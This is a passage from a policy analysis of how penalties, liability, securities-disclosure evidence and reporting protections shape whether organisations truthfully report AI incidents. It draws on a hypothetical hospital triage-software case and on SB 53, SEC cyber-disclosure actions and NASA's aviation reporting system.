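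A 2021 order from the US federal road-safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. At 2025 rates, federal vehicle-safety law allowed penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily rate, a single violation would take nearly fourteen years to reach that ceiling, and a report that stayed false for one year would cost the company about $10 million.

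Solving the condition for *p* gives the share of lies that an authority would have to uncover for each of these penalties to work:

$$p \ge \frac{r}{h+m}$$

| Penalty (harm liability $10m) | *m* | *p* needed if honesty costs $10m | *p* needed if honesty costs $2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | $1m | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| SB 53 with the earlier maximum | $10m | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Crash order, false for 30 days | $0.8m | 0.92 | 0.18 |
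| Crash order, false for a year | $10.2m | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Crash order, at the ceiling | $139m | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Nobody has measured *p* for AI incidents. To deter concealment of a $10 million harm with a $1 million penalty, California would need to uncover nine lies in ten, which is unlikely for an authority that depends on the developer for most of its evidence. A prosecutor might lower that rate by counting several violations in one incident. The required rate rises with the harm, because the penalty stays the same. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. For a $1 billion harm, the authority would have to uncover 99.9% of lies, and the reporting penalty would have practically no influence on what the developer decided to say.

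A higher maximum penalty has limited effect. Heyes notes that a firm can never pay more than its assets, and that some large companies put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with little money. If a start-up is worth $20 million and already owes $10 million for the harm, a $90 million penalty is in effect a $10 million one.

Penalties that grow daily can also discourage a company from correcting a mistake, as a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). A company that finds and corrects an error several months after filing provides evidence of its own offence. The witness wanted a higher one-time fine instead. Under the crash order's daily rate, a developer that discovered on day 200 that it had named the wrong cause could face up to $5.6 million in penalties if it reported the error. Causes often take months to establish, so a legislature that wants accurate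 ones should let reporters correct honest mistakes without penalty for a reasonable period after finding them.

### When blaming AI pays

Sometimes the false answer is that AI was to blame. A company may want to impress investors, or a hospital may want to pass a bill to its software supplier. Let *b* be the benefit of blaming AI for something it did not cause, *q* the probability that someone exposes the claim, and *n* the penalty for making it. Honesty pays when

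$$b \le qn$$

If a false claim lets the hospital shift $4 million of liability to the developer, and one such claim in ten is exposed, the penalty for over-attribution has to be at least $40 million to deter it, or $36 million if the hospital also loses the $4 million when exposed. A mandate that punishes only under-attribution sets this penalty at zero, so any benefit makes the false claim worthwhile.

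A one-sided penalty also distorts the answers of organisations that gain nothing from blaming AI and don't know whether it contributed. Suppose that naming AI costs a hospital $450,000 in publicity and follow-up questions, that the penalty for wrongly leaving it out is $90 million, and that the authority catches one omission in ten. Ignoring harm liability, omitting AI when it did contribute then costs the hospital $9 million on average. The hospital will name AI whenever it thinks the chance that AI contributed is above 5%, because 5% of $9 million is $450,000.

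If wrongly naming AI also carries an equal penalty, with the same chance of discovery, the hospital will name AI only when it thinks the chance that AI played a part is above about 53%. We can see the effect on the record by imagining 1,000 doubtful events, spread evenly from those where AI almost certainly played no part to those where it almost certainly did.

| | Penalty only for omitting AI | Equal penalties both ways |
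|---|---|---|
| Reports that name AI | 950 | 475 |
| Of these, wrong | 451 (47%) | 113 (24%) |
| Events where AI contributed but the report omits it | 1 | 138 |

This defensive over-reporting resembles behaviour Heyes describes in pollution control. When inspectors sometimes penalise innocent firms, those that can cut emissions cheaply may cut them further than the law requires, to be safe. The extra cuts do no damage, but 451 wrong attributions would mislead anyone who wanted to know which software was dangerous.

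Equal penalties are not obviously better, since they also lose 138 real cases. Both columns are poor because the hospital has to turn an uncertain belief into a yes or a no. If it could answer "possibly", and risked a penalty only for saying something it knew to be false, it would have no reason to guess in either direction. California has moved some way towards this. The California Assembly analysis lists an exemption for a developer's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. But a dishonest reporter can also plead good faith, and the plea will often succeed when several causes are partly true. The exemption therefore lowers *p* in the condition, so the penalty for the lies that an authority can prove has to rise.

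### Firms that would rather not know

The truth-telling condition assumes that the hospital knows what its software did. If the duty to report begins only when the hospital knows, it can choose never to check, and so avoid deciding between a truthful report that costs it money and a risky lie. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) is the starting point for the economic case for worrying about this. It concerns companies that are liable for their employees' wrongdoing, but the logic extends to software.

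Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) illustrates this with a firm that can choose whether to monitor its employees. If it doesn't monitor, five employees will each commit a wrong, and the authorities will detect each wrong with a probability of one in five. The firm therefore expects to pay one full sanction. If it monitors, only three will, but the records it creates raise the probability of detection to one in two. It then expects to pay one and a half sanctions, plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring prevents two wrongs but leaves the firm worse off. Increasing the sanction gives the firm even more reason not to monitor, because monitoring always adds half a sanction to what it expects to pay.

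Monitoring has a deterrent effect, which reduces the number of wrongs, and a liability enhancement effect, which makes the remaining ones easier to prove. Whether it lowers a firm's expected penalties depends on which effect is larger. The balance can differ between software and employees because a developer can remove some software faults for good. For example, if a hospital finds that its triage software misreads patients' ages, the developer can fix the bug permanently. If monitoring cut the number of harmful events from five to one, the firm's expected penalty would fall from one sanction to half a sanction, and monitoring would be worthwhile as long as it cost less than the half saved. Deliberate ignorance is a better strategy for faults that a developer can detect but not eliminate, such as a language model's tendency to invent facts, because each investigation adds to the record of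 known failures and does little to prevent new ones.

Pfaff and Sanchirico examine the same problem in environmental audits, where a firm may not know whether it is breaking the law. They cite the Coors Brewing Company, which paid for a review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state used Coors's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known of the violations without the review. The case gave other breweries that heard about it a good reason not to commission reviews of their own.

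Their model shows a less obvious problem, which is that a fine large enough to make a firm repair a known fault can be too small to make it look for faults. Suppose that a hidden fault will do $10 million of harm, an audit costs $1 million and a repair costs $6 million. The regulator detects an unrepaired fault 30% of the time if the firm has audited itself and 15% of the time if it has not. The regulator sets the fine at $33.3 million, so that a firm that knows about the fault faces an expected fine of $10 million and repairs it. But a firm that has never looked expects to pay only 0.15 × 33.3 = $5 million. Auditing and repairing would cost it $7 million, so it doesn't look, even though society would gain from spending that $7 million to avoid $10 million of harm.

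This mechanism could lead hospitals to investigate less when penalties for false causes rise, leaving the regulator with fewer usable reports. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2016), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model a firm that decides how hard to search for information and then what to disclose. In their model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also reduces the search. When society values even selectively reported information, the best fine may be below the maximum.

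Not everyone thinks this justifies lighter penalties for companies. Coffee (2022) attributes the view that harsh penalties reduce monitoring to critics with an economic outlook, and stresses that the law deters managers least and that they are best placed to monitor a company. Hamdani and Klement claim only that harsh penalties on the whole firm might discourage monitoring within professional firms such as accountancies.

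### Duties that make ignorance expensive

**A duty to monitor** removes the advantage of not looking for wrongdoing. In Arlen and Kraakman's simplest version, a firm that monitors properly pays no sanction for the wrongs that occur anyway. If the sanction is twice the cost of monitoring, a firm that monitors pays only that cost, which is half of what it would expect to pay in sanctions if it didn't monitor.

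Under full immunity, a careful firm no longer pays for the harm it does, so it may sell more of a dangerous product than it should. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a high sanction that is reduced, but not to zero, if the firm monitors and reports. In their example, the full sanction is $12 million and monitoring costs $3 million. Without monitoring, the firm expects to pay $12 million. With monitoring and no reduction, it expects to pay 1.5 sanctions plus the cost of monitoring, or 1.5 × 12 + 3 = $21 million. Halving the sanction to $6 million lowers that total to 1.5 × 6 + 3 = $12 million, the break-even point. With any smaller reduction, the firm would still expect to pay more if it monitored than if it didn't.

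Courts also have to decide what counts as proper monitoring, and they have little settled practice to guide them on AI systems. Arlen and Kraakman accept that uncertain standards lead firms to monitor too much or too little, but argue that even a badly specified duty produces some monitoring where strict liability might produce none.

**A duty to keep logs** is easier to enforce. Arlen and Kraakman observe that courts can assess equipment such as cameras and tape recorders more easily than human effort. Similarly, it is easier to establish whether a hospital kept a record of each ranking its triage software made for two years than whether it "diligently reviewed" the software. If every hospital has to keep the same records, most of the evidence already exists when a hospital looks into a fault, so its investigation creates less new evidence against it. A duty to keep logs doesn't require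 anyone to read them, though, so it works best when an outsider can ask for them.

Pfaff and Sanchirico would go further and fine firms more if they have not investigated. In the example above, a fine of $66.7 million for a firm that never looked would give it the same expected fine, $10 million, as a firm that did. Regulators can seldom observe how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose inferring it from how the violation came to light. A firm that has audited itself tends to leave revealing documents. Suppose that documents feature in 70% of cases where the regulator catches an audited firm, but only 20% where it catches an unaudited one. With the 30% and 15% detection rates used earlier, the expected fine equals the harm for both firms if the fine is one and a third times the harm when there are documents and eight times the harm when there are none. (The article prints the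 smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but with its own probabilities the expected fines match the harm only at one and a third times.) For an AI incident, the equivalent would be a much heavier penalty when a regulator learns of a fault from patients and finds that the hospital has no internal record of it.

Another of their proposals is to punish firms for not knowing about harms they would have repaired if they had known. This works particularly well for harms that are easy to fix. If a developer could have corrected the ranking error in an afternoon, its failure to find the error is hard to excuse.

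**A duty to report that starts with an allegation** spares prosecutors from having to prove what managers knew and when, because the allegation has a date. If a patient complains that software delayed her treatment, the hospital has to file a report within a fixed time, whether or not it believes her. Some allegations will be mistaken or malicious, so the first report should record only the allegation and the basic facts, and leave the cause open. This trigger fails if nobody complains, for example because a patient never learns that software ranked her, so it needs to be backed by a duty to monitor or keep logs.

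### Where the condition breaks down

The condition describes a single organisation, but few AI incidents involve only one. If inspectors uncover 10% of the hospital's lies and the developer's separate report would expose 30% of them independently, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. The penalty needed then falls from $90 million to $17 million. But the developer may prefer the same false story, and both may blame the nurse, in which case the developer's report would not help expose the lie. Blaming each other causes a different problem. Heyes describes a model by Nowell and Shogren in which polluters who share responsibility for damage compete to shift the blame. Each spends too much on contesting its share, and both pollute more.

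More generally, *p* depends on the penalty, because a larger penalty gives a company more reason to hire lawyers or make its operations hard to inspect. In Heyes's model, companies can invest in being difficult to inspect, so stiffer penalties or more frequent inspections can make pollution worse. He concludes that inspections should be less frequent and more thorough.

Reputational loss can far exceed the legal sums. If naming AI as the cause costs the hospital $20 million in lost patients, and exposure of a lie costs it the same, then *r* and *h* are each $30 million and the necessary penalty rises to $270 million. Confidential reports would avoid much of the reputational loss. The necessary penalty would also be lower if patients punished a cover-up far more than a malfunction, because the additional loss would itself deter lying.

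Insurance can lower the penalty needed to keep a hospital honest. If an insurer pays all but $1 million of the damages and none of the penalty, the hospital has only $1 million to lose by being honest, and a $9 million penalty is enough. But the insurer would still pay the other $9 million in damages, and liability policies commonly forbid policyholders to admit fault without the insurer's consent. The pressure to stay silent may therefore come from the insurer, which the reporting law may not mention.

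Employees' interests also matter. A product manager who approved the software could lose their job over an honest report, and may have moved to another company before anyone discovers a false one. A penalty imposed on the hospital years later has little influence on that person. Admati and colleagues argue that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement against both companies and managers. A nurse who expects to be blamed might gladly tell the regulator about the software, but she has little legal incentive to do so. Angelucci and Han note that existing schemes mostly reduce sanctions for companies that report, often protecting the employees involved too, and that few schemes cover employees who report on their own.

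Finally, some people tell the truth even when it isn't in their interest. Friesen and Gangadharan (2010), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, gave participants in an experiment a production task in which accidents could happen. Some had to report their accidents and others could choose whether to. Dishonesty was widespread, but participants reported more accidents when reporting was compulsory. Heyes finds similar evidence in real enforcement data, with statistical estimates that predict some honest reporting even without enforcement. The $90 million figure is therefore the penalty needed to persuade a hospital with no scruples. A smaller penalty will persuade some of the others, and a clear legal duty to answer may persuade a few more at no cost, but the organisations that stay silent will tend to be the ones with the most to hide.

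## What securities disclosure shows about legal risk and stated causes

Nobody has yet measured how legal risk changes what organisations say about AI failures. Accounting researchers have studied something similar for decades, because listed companies have to explain their results to investors who may sue them. This research bears on whether a company that fears liability gives a more accurate explanation or only a more cautious one, which the truth-telling condition leaves open.

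### How companies explain their results

Listed companies usually publish a commentary with their accounts, in which managers explain why profits rose or fell. *Financial performance explanations and institutional setting* (Aerts and Tarca, 2010) compared the 2003 commentaries of 172 companies from the same five industries in the US, Canada, the UK and Australia. American and Canadian managers were less assertive in their causal explanations (roughly, less inclined to claim credit) and less defensive (less inclined to make excuses) than British and Australian managers. They also wrote longer and more formal explanations, with more technical accounting language. These tendencies were strongest in the US, where companies face the most enforcement from regulators and private plaintiffs combined.

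The technical language suggests that explanations with fewer boasts and excuses are not necessarily more honest. A company that attributes lower profit to "a reduced gross margin" is correct about the arithmetic but leaves out why the margin fell. The hospital in the triage case could do the same by reporting "delayed escalation following a low urgency score", which blames neither the software nor the nurse. Aerts and Tarca conclude that higher expected legal costs make explanations more elaborate but also more risk-averse, and that this may well reduce their value. They compared four countries in one year, and those countries differ in business customs and reporting rules as well as in lawsuits. They also studied how managers framed causes and did not test whether the causes were true.

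Kimbrough and Wang (2014), in *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?*, came closer to testing the causes themselves. They read the earnings announcements of 94 randomly chosen companies from 1999 to 2005. They classed an explanation as seemingly self-serving if it credited the company's own actions for meeting or beating analysts' forecasts, or blamed outside events for missing them. Such explanations appeared in 1,023 of 1,790 company quarters, or 57%.

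The researchers could not observe the true causes, so they measured how plausible the stated causes were. They looked at how many other companies in the industry had also reported bad news, and at how closely the company's earnings usually followed those of its industry and the wider market. An airline that blames fuel prices for a bad quarter is easier to believe if other airlines also had a bad quarter and its profits normally move with theirs. A company's claim of credit for good results is most believable when its rivals did badly and its profits don't usually move with theirs.

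Accounting Today's *Investors Prove Wise at Judging Self-Serving Earnings Explanations* gives the average share returns, relative to the market, over the three days around the announcement:

| Result and explanation | Most plausible | Least plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Better than forecast, and the company takes the credit | +4.77% | −0.79% |
| Worse than forecast, and the company blames outside events | −1.42% | −5.11% |

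Investors therefore heavily discounted weak explanations, and they seem to have been right, because the plausibility measures were also related to how long the good or bad results lasted. But companies kept offering implausible explanations. These companies tended to be larger and followed by more analysts, and insider trading around their announcements was more likely. Greater scrutiny did not stop them from slanting their explanations, perhaps because it also increased what they could gain if investors believed them.

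When a company's rivals also had a bad quarter, it can plausibly blame market conditions for its results even if its own problems caused them. Kimbrough told the Smith School of Business' *Cutting Through the Spin* (2014) that many companies blamed missed earnings on the attacks of 11 September 2001 even when the attacks had played no part. He added that the facts a company cites may be true but irrelevant to its results. Similarly, a hospital could blame a real staff shortage for a delay that its software caused.

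### Lawsuits and silence

Evidence from shareholder lawsuits suggests that legal risk makes companies less forthcoming. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, examined companies involved in 827 class actions that investors filed between 1996 and 2005 over the companies' disclosures. After the lawsuits, the companies were less likely to hold earnings conference calls or issue earnings forecasts. The forecasts they did issue covered shorter periods, were less likely to contain numbers, and gave wider ranges when they did. They were no less accurate than before, so managers had apparently become less willing to say anything specific that investors might later hold against them, rather than worse at forecasting.

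A commentary, *Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’* (2009), accepts that the decline looks robust but raises questions about the study. One difficulty is that a company facing a class action has often just had unexpected bad news, and might have become more cautious even if nobody had sued.

A better test uses a change that makes lawsuits easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the companies. Joel Houston and three co-authors used a 1999 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. The ruling required investors there to plead facts strongly suggesting that a company had been "deliberately reckless", while ordinary recklessness was still enough elsewhere. Class actions fell by 50% more in the Ninth Circuit than in other circuits, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit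 risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019).

The researchers matched 467 companies in those states with 467 similar companies outside them. Before the ruling, the two groups issued forecasts about equally often. Three years after it, the Ninth Circuit companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5. In 2007 the Supreme Court replaced the Ninth Circuit's stricter standard with a more uniform one, which raised the risk of lawsuits there, and companies became more likely to issue forecasts again. A 2001 change in Nevada law that reduced the risk of lawsuits also led companies to disclose less, as the 1999 ruling had.

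*Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found the opposite result with a different kind of lawsuit. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf for wrongs such as self-dealing. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted "universal demand" laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to sue before they can do so themselves. Boards usually refuse, since most of their members would be defendants. After these laws passed, the number of earnings forecasts rose by about 29% at the sample average, managers' commentaries in annual reports grew by 7%, and voluntary filings about company events rose by 8%. Companies issued more forecasts of both good and bad news, and the forecasts became more precise. The increase was concentrated in companies that had faced a higher risk of derivative suits.

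This result depends on the laws having reduced the threat of a suit, and later research disputes that they did. *The need to validate exogenous shocks* (Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, 2022) found that the laws had no meaningful effect on the number of derivative suits between 1996 and 2015, and found no evidence that they changed voluntary disclosure. In a 2021 piece with the same title (Toynbee, 2021), one of the co-authors explains that derivative suits were rare in the adopting states both before and after the change, that small changes to the statistical model altered the results, and that some of the supposed effects had begun before the laws passed. Bourveau and colleagues checked their data for earlier changes and found none. The Ninth Circuit evidence is still stronger, because the number of lawsuits clearly fell and the effect reversed when the rule did.

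The studies' findings may also differ because lawsuits threaten companies in two ways. Robinson, Skinner and Wang distinguish the fear of being sued for withholding information, which encourages disclosure, from the fear of being sued for disclosing something that turns out to be wrong, which discourages it. They note that earlier research has found each to dominate in different circumstances. Managers whose company has just been sued over its statements have good reason to feel the second fear more strongly. In the truth-telling condition, suits over statements raise the cost of honesty, *r*, while suits over silence raise the cost of concealment. A legislature that makes it easier to bring either kind of suit raises both costs, so it cannot know in advance whether reports will become more candid.

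Most of this research concerns forecasts, whereas an incident report describes the past. Research on environmental disclosure, which LexBlog summarises, suggests that companies saw a relatively high risk of litigation in publishing their past emissions and a relatively low one in describing environmental risks or setting targets. This makes sense because an outsider can show that a past figure is wrong but can't easily show that a possible future danger was not a danger. A statement that software caused an injury last March is also a claim about the past, so it carries the higher risk.

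### Warnings that cover everything

US lawmakers have tried to reward companies for being specific. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for forecasts and other forward-looking statements. A company avoids liability for such a statement if it adds "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could cause a different outcome. Congress stated in its report on the law that boilerplate would not be enough. In 2005 the SEC required most listed companies to describe their main risks in every annual report.

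In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2014) used these two changes to compare a legal incentive with a mandate. They estimated each company's chance of facing a securities class action, then randomly sampled 181 high-risk and 112 low-risk companies and read their warnings from 1996 to 2010. While warnings were voluntary, the high-risk companies wrote more of them, revised them more and used plainer language. The high-risk companies' median warning grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. The low-risk companies' median never exceeded 600 words before the mandate. It then rose sharply, but usually stayed below half the high-risk figure.

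To measure copying, Nelson and Pritchard divided each text into overlapping three-word phrases. Their score is the number of phrases that two years' warnings share, divided by the number of different phrases in both:

$$\text{Resemblance} = \frac{|S(A) \cap S(B)|}{|S(A) \cup S(B)|}$$

For example, "software may rank patients incorrectly" has three such phrases and "software may rank patients too low" has four. They share two of the five different phrases, so the score is 0.4. Warnings from two different companies typically scored about 0.02. Warnings from the same company in consecutive years scored about 0.61 in the high-risk group and 0.77 in the low-risk group, so even high-risk companies reused most of their text. The low-risk companies' score dropped when the mandate began, then quickly returned to its old level.

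Still, among high-risk companies, unexpectedly long warnings predicted more volatile share prices the following year. While warnings were voluntary, those from high-risk companies also revealed significantly more about future risk than those from low-risk companies, but this difference disappeared once warnings became mandatory. This is probably the best evidence that fear of liability can make a disclosure more informative. But it concerns how risky a company is, which the company can disclose without identifying the cause of any particular failure. The safe harbour does not require the warning to mention the risk that eventually makes the forecast wrong.

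Courts may also have taught companies to be vague. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* notes that one federal appeals court requires a company to show that its warning was not boilerplate. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) tested what judges do in practice, using 144 lawsuits in which a judge had ruled on whether the warnings were adequate, and found that judges were less likely to fault longer or less specific warnings. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile for length reduced the probability of an unfavourable ruling by 7.6%, and the same move for vagueness reduced it by 13.7%. One judge supported a ruling for Motorola by pointing out that its warnings ran to more than eight pages.

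A vague warning covers more possible outcomes, so it is more likely to cover the one that happened. The advantage of vague warnings came mainly from leaving out proper nouns, such as names of people, organisations and places. The equivalent in an AI incident report would be leaving out the name of the model or its supplier, which is what another hospital most needs to know. The results are only correlations, and the longer, vaguer warnings may have been better in other ways.

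The SEC's own reviewers seem to have a milder version of the same habit. They were about half a percentage point less likely to query warnings that resembled those of other companies in the industry. In a sample of 200 letters that raised queries, they asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one seven times. Huang notes that companies treat these warnings as insurance against lawsuits.

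The developer of the triage software might write in its annual report that "our products use artificial intelligence, which may produce inaccurate outputs that could harm patients and our reputation". This invented sentence would be as true after forty wrong rankings as before the first, so an investor could not tell from it whether the software had failed. Companies can be vague about past events too. For example, Oracle's separate statements about its shrinking workforce and its use of AI do not show how many of the 21,000 lost jobs were due to AI.

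### Known intrusions described as possible ones

The safe harbour does have a limit. Pillsbury's *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful* explains that it does not protect a warning that something might happen when the company knows that it is already happening. In October 2024 the SEC applied similar reasoning to four technology companies. Hackers had compromised Orion, a network-management product from the software company SolarWinds, and used it to reach SolarWinds' customers. The SEC alleged that these four customers had learned of the intrusions in 2020 or 2021 and then negligently played them down to investors. Infosecurity Magazine's *SEC Charges Tech Firms Over Misleading SolarWinds Hack Disclosures* and Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* describe the allegations:

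| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC said it knew or left out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyber intrusions were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | An intruder had accessed a "limited number" of emails | The intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | A generic description of cyber risks | It knew of the intrusion | $995,000 |
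| Mimecast | It had suffered an attack | Details that the SEC considered important to investors | $990,000 |

All four companies settled without admitting or denying the charges, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Charges Four Companies for Downplaying Cyber Incidents* (2024). The SEC went furthest in the Check Point case. According to Willkie's *The SEC Settles Enforcement Actions with Four Companies for Cyber Disclosure Failures* (2024), the SEC had previously objected to companies that called a risk hypothetical after it had occurred, but it found Check Point's warning misleading because the warning was not tailored to the company.

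Two SEC commissioners dissented, accusing the agency of regulating by enforcement and of relying on undisclosed details that were immaterial, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*. Bloomberg Law's *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk for Companies* argues more broadly against liability for risk warnings. It says that readers understand a "risk" as a possibility about the future, so a warning doesn't imply that nothing has gone wrong yet, and that companies facing liability for their warnings may offer fewer forecasts. The point about readers seems weak when a company knows that an intruder has taken gigabytes of its data, because an investor who reads that intrusions "could" happen will reasonably assume that the company would mention one that had.

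The SEC has since dropped the case at the centre of this campaign. It sued SolarWinds and its head of security in October 2023, and in July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims. The judge allowed claims about a security statement to proceed, at least over its passages on passwords and access controls. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, the judge dismissed claims over the filings in which SolarWinds first told investors about the attack, finding that the filings were not misleading. The SEC dropped the remaining claims on 20 November 2025. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency attributed the decision to its discretion and said that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Jenkins (2025) notes that the dismissal coincided with a report of a significant fall in SEC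 actions against public companies that year.

The four settlements still stand, and private investors can sue regardless of the SEC's priorities. Milstead and Foster (2024), in *Beware of Potential Securities Litigation Over Risk Factor*, had already warned companies about Ninth Circuit decisions that allow such suits when a company describes a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. But a developer deciding today how to describe a known AI fault would be right to think a federal penalty is less likely than it was in 2024.

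In all four cases, the SEC objected to what the companies said about whether an intrusion had happened and how serious it was, not to a stated cause. It could compare their statements with what they already knew. A case against a hospital that reported "human error" would be much harder, because the nurse did accept the ranking. The SEC cases therefore support penalties for hiding a known event, but they give little reason to expect that a regulator could punish an organisation for choosing selectively among several true causes.

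### What carries over to AI incidents

Fear of liability can make companies disclose more, but there is little evidence that it makes the causes they state more accurate. Most of the studies count forecasts or words, or measure how precise or cautious the language is. A regulator who used the same measures on AI incident reports could rate an explanation highly because it is long and carefully worded, even if it is useless.

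The Ninth Circuit result is most relevant to voluntary reports, such as those of near misses, because forecasts are also voluntary and a company can always stop issuing them. A mandate removes that option, but it doesn't stop organisations from writing vaguer reports. On this evidence, a hospital that must report and fears a lawsuit will probably write that "multiple factors contributed to the delay". Experience with risk warnings also suggests that a mandate will bring in organisations that previously said nothing, and that many of them will soon copy their report from the year before.

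Investors are also much better placed than patients to punish an organisation for withholding information. When bad news emerges, they can see the share price fall, and a class action can combine thousands of small losses into a claim worth a lawyer's time. The heart-attack patient has no share price to alert her and may never learn that software ranked her. The hospital therefore has good reason to fear a suit if its report names the software, and little reason to fear one if it doesn't. Stronger liability for harm would probably make the hospital more cautious in its report, even if the same change made listed companies more open with their shareholders.

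The developer may respond differently if it is a listed company. Its investors could sue if it hid a fault in forty hospitals and the share price fell when the news came out. A single injury would probably be too small to matter to investors, so the pressure to disclose is weakest for the early, isolated failures that a regulator would most like to hear about. A privately owned developer would face even less of this pressure.

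A regulator could still test explanations the way investors test a company's account of its earnings, by comparing each one with what happened elsewhere. If one hospital out of forty reports a dangerous delay and blames a nurse, it may well be right, but if thirty hospitals using the same version of the software report similar delays and each blames its own staff, their explanations are very hard to believe. This comparison only works if all forty hospitals report their delays and software version, even when they are sure the software wasn't involved.

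## Deciding what a truthful report is protected from

A regulator can compare forty hospitals' explanations only if the hospitals report candidly, but each will worry about what a patient's lawyer, an inspector or a journalist might do with its report. A legislature can ease that worry by limiting how people may use the report, or by reducing what the reporter owes after filing it. Every such limit has a drawback, because the people it restrains often have good reasons to want the information.

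### Five protections and the costs they leave

**Confidentiality** is the weakest protection. California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist cannot get one with a public records request. The state office that receives the reports may still share them with other agencies. The exemption also doesn't stop a patient who sues from asking a court to order the developer to hand over its copy.

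**A statement that a report is not an admission** goes slightly further. Makers of medical devices in the US must tell the Food and Drug Administration when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Under the reporting rule, filing is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the event, and the company may deny that it did. Such a statement prevents anyone from arguing that the developer of the triage software conceded fault merely by filing. But if its engineers wrote in the report that the software had ignored the patient's jaw pain, a jury may still hear that sentence.

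**A bar on use as evidence** keeps the report out of a damages suit. US law has one for the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports and another for the accident reports that railways file themselves. The board's bar covers its conclusions about cause, but both sides can still use its investigators' factual reports in court. Under medical device law, a hospital's report about a device is inadmissible in a private suit unless the hospital knew the report was false. Manufacturers have no equivalent bar. If the triage software counted as a device, the hospital could therefore write more freely about the wrong ranking than the developer, which knows far more about why it happened.

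**Reduced penalties** lower what the reporter owes the regulator, while **immunity** removes a claim. Immunity can cover the regulator's fines, injured people's lawsuits or both, so a drafter who writes only "immunity" leaves open the main question of which claims it removes.

| Protection | What it blocks | What the hospital still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Public records requests, and much of the publicity | Fines, lawsuits, and court orders to produce its own copy |
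| No admission | The argument that filing concedes fault | Fines, publicity, and use of the report's contents in court |
| Bar on use as evidence | Use of the report in a damages suit | Fines, publicity, and a suit based on logs and witnesses |
| Reduced penalties | Some or all of the regulator's fine | Damages and publicity |
| Immunity | The claim itself | Publicity, and claims by anyone the immunity does not cover |

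The order from weakest to strongest is approximate. If a regulator forgives a hospital's entire fine but the hospital still owes the patient $10 million, a bar on using the report as evidence might have been worth more.

### Aviation's case for no-blame reporting

Advocates of strong protection usually point to NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from the mid-1970s. Pilots and other staff can report their own mistakes, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the accounts. The Federal Aviation Administration can still record a violation if it learns of the mistake from another source, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has no other violation on record from the previous five years.

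Protection under NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot is not competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

The argument for this arrangement is that most of the reports would not exist without it. A pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway may be the only person who knows why. If fear of suspension keeps that pilot quiet, the FAA has nobody to punish and other pilots learn nothing, so the public loses very little when the account is protected. The FAA seems to accept this reasoning, since, according to Wei and Heim, it now runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation staff.

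The same argument works well for a near miss with the triage software, when the nurses' account may be the only record of the fault. It is much weaker for the woman who waited three hours, whose case resembles the accidents that NASA's system excludes. That system also protects individual workers, who fear for their licences, but not the airlines that employ them.

The evidence that the system improves safety is weaker than its reputation suggests. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, cite a 2004 government audit which found that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme for measuring the system's overall effectiveness.

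### What injured people lose

The hospital's report could be the only document that connects the software's ranking to the heart-attack patient's injury. If the law protects other patients by keeping the report from both the public and the courts, she has to reconstruct the event from logs she may not know exist, and she may lose compensation as a result.

Advocates of no-blame reporting can reply that without protection the hospital would not have written a candid report, so she would have had none to use. This is convincing for voluntary reports. But when reporting is mandatory, the hospital has to file something anyway, and protection can only make the report more candid. The case for denying her the evidence is therefore weaker.

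Protection doesn't guarantee even that extra frankness. If organisations are protected just for filing a report, a hospital that writes "delayed escalation, under internal review" gets as much protection as one that hands over its logs. Evidence can partly answer whether organisations behave this way, and the best evidence comes from pollution control.

### Who confesses to the EPA

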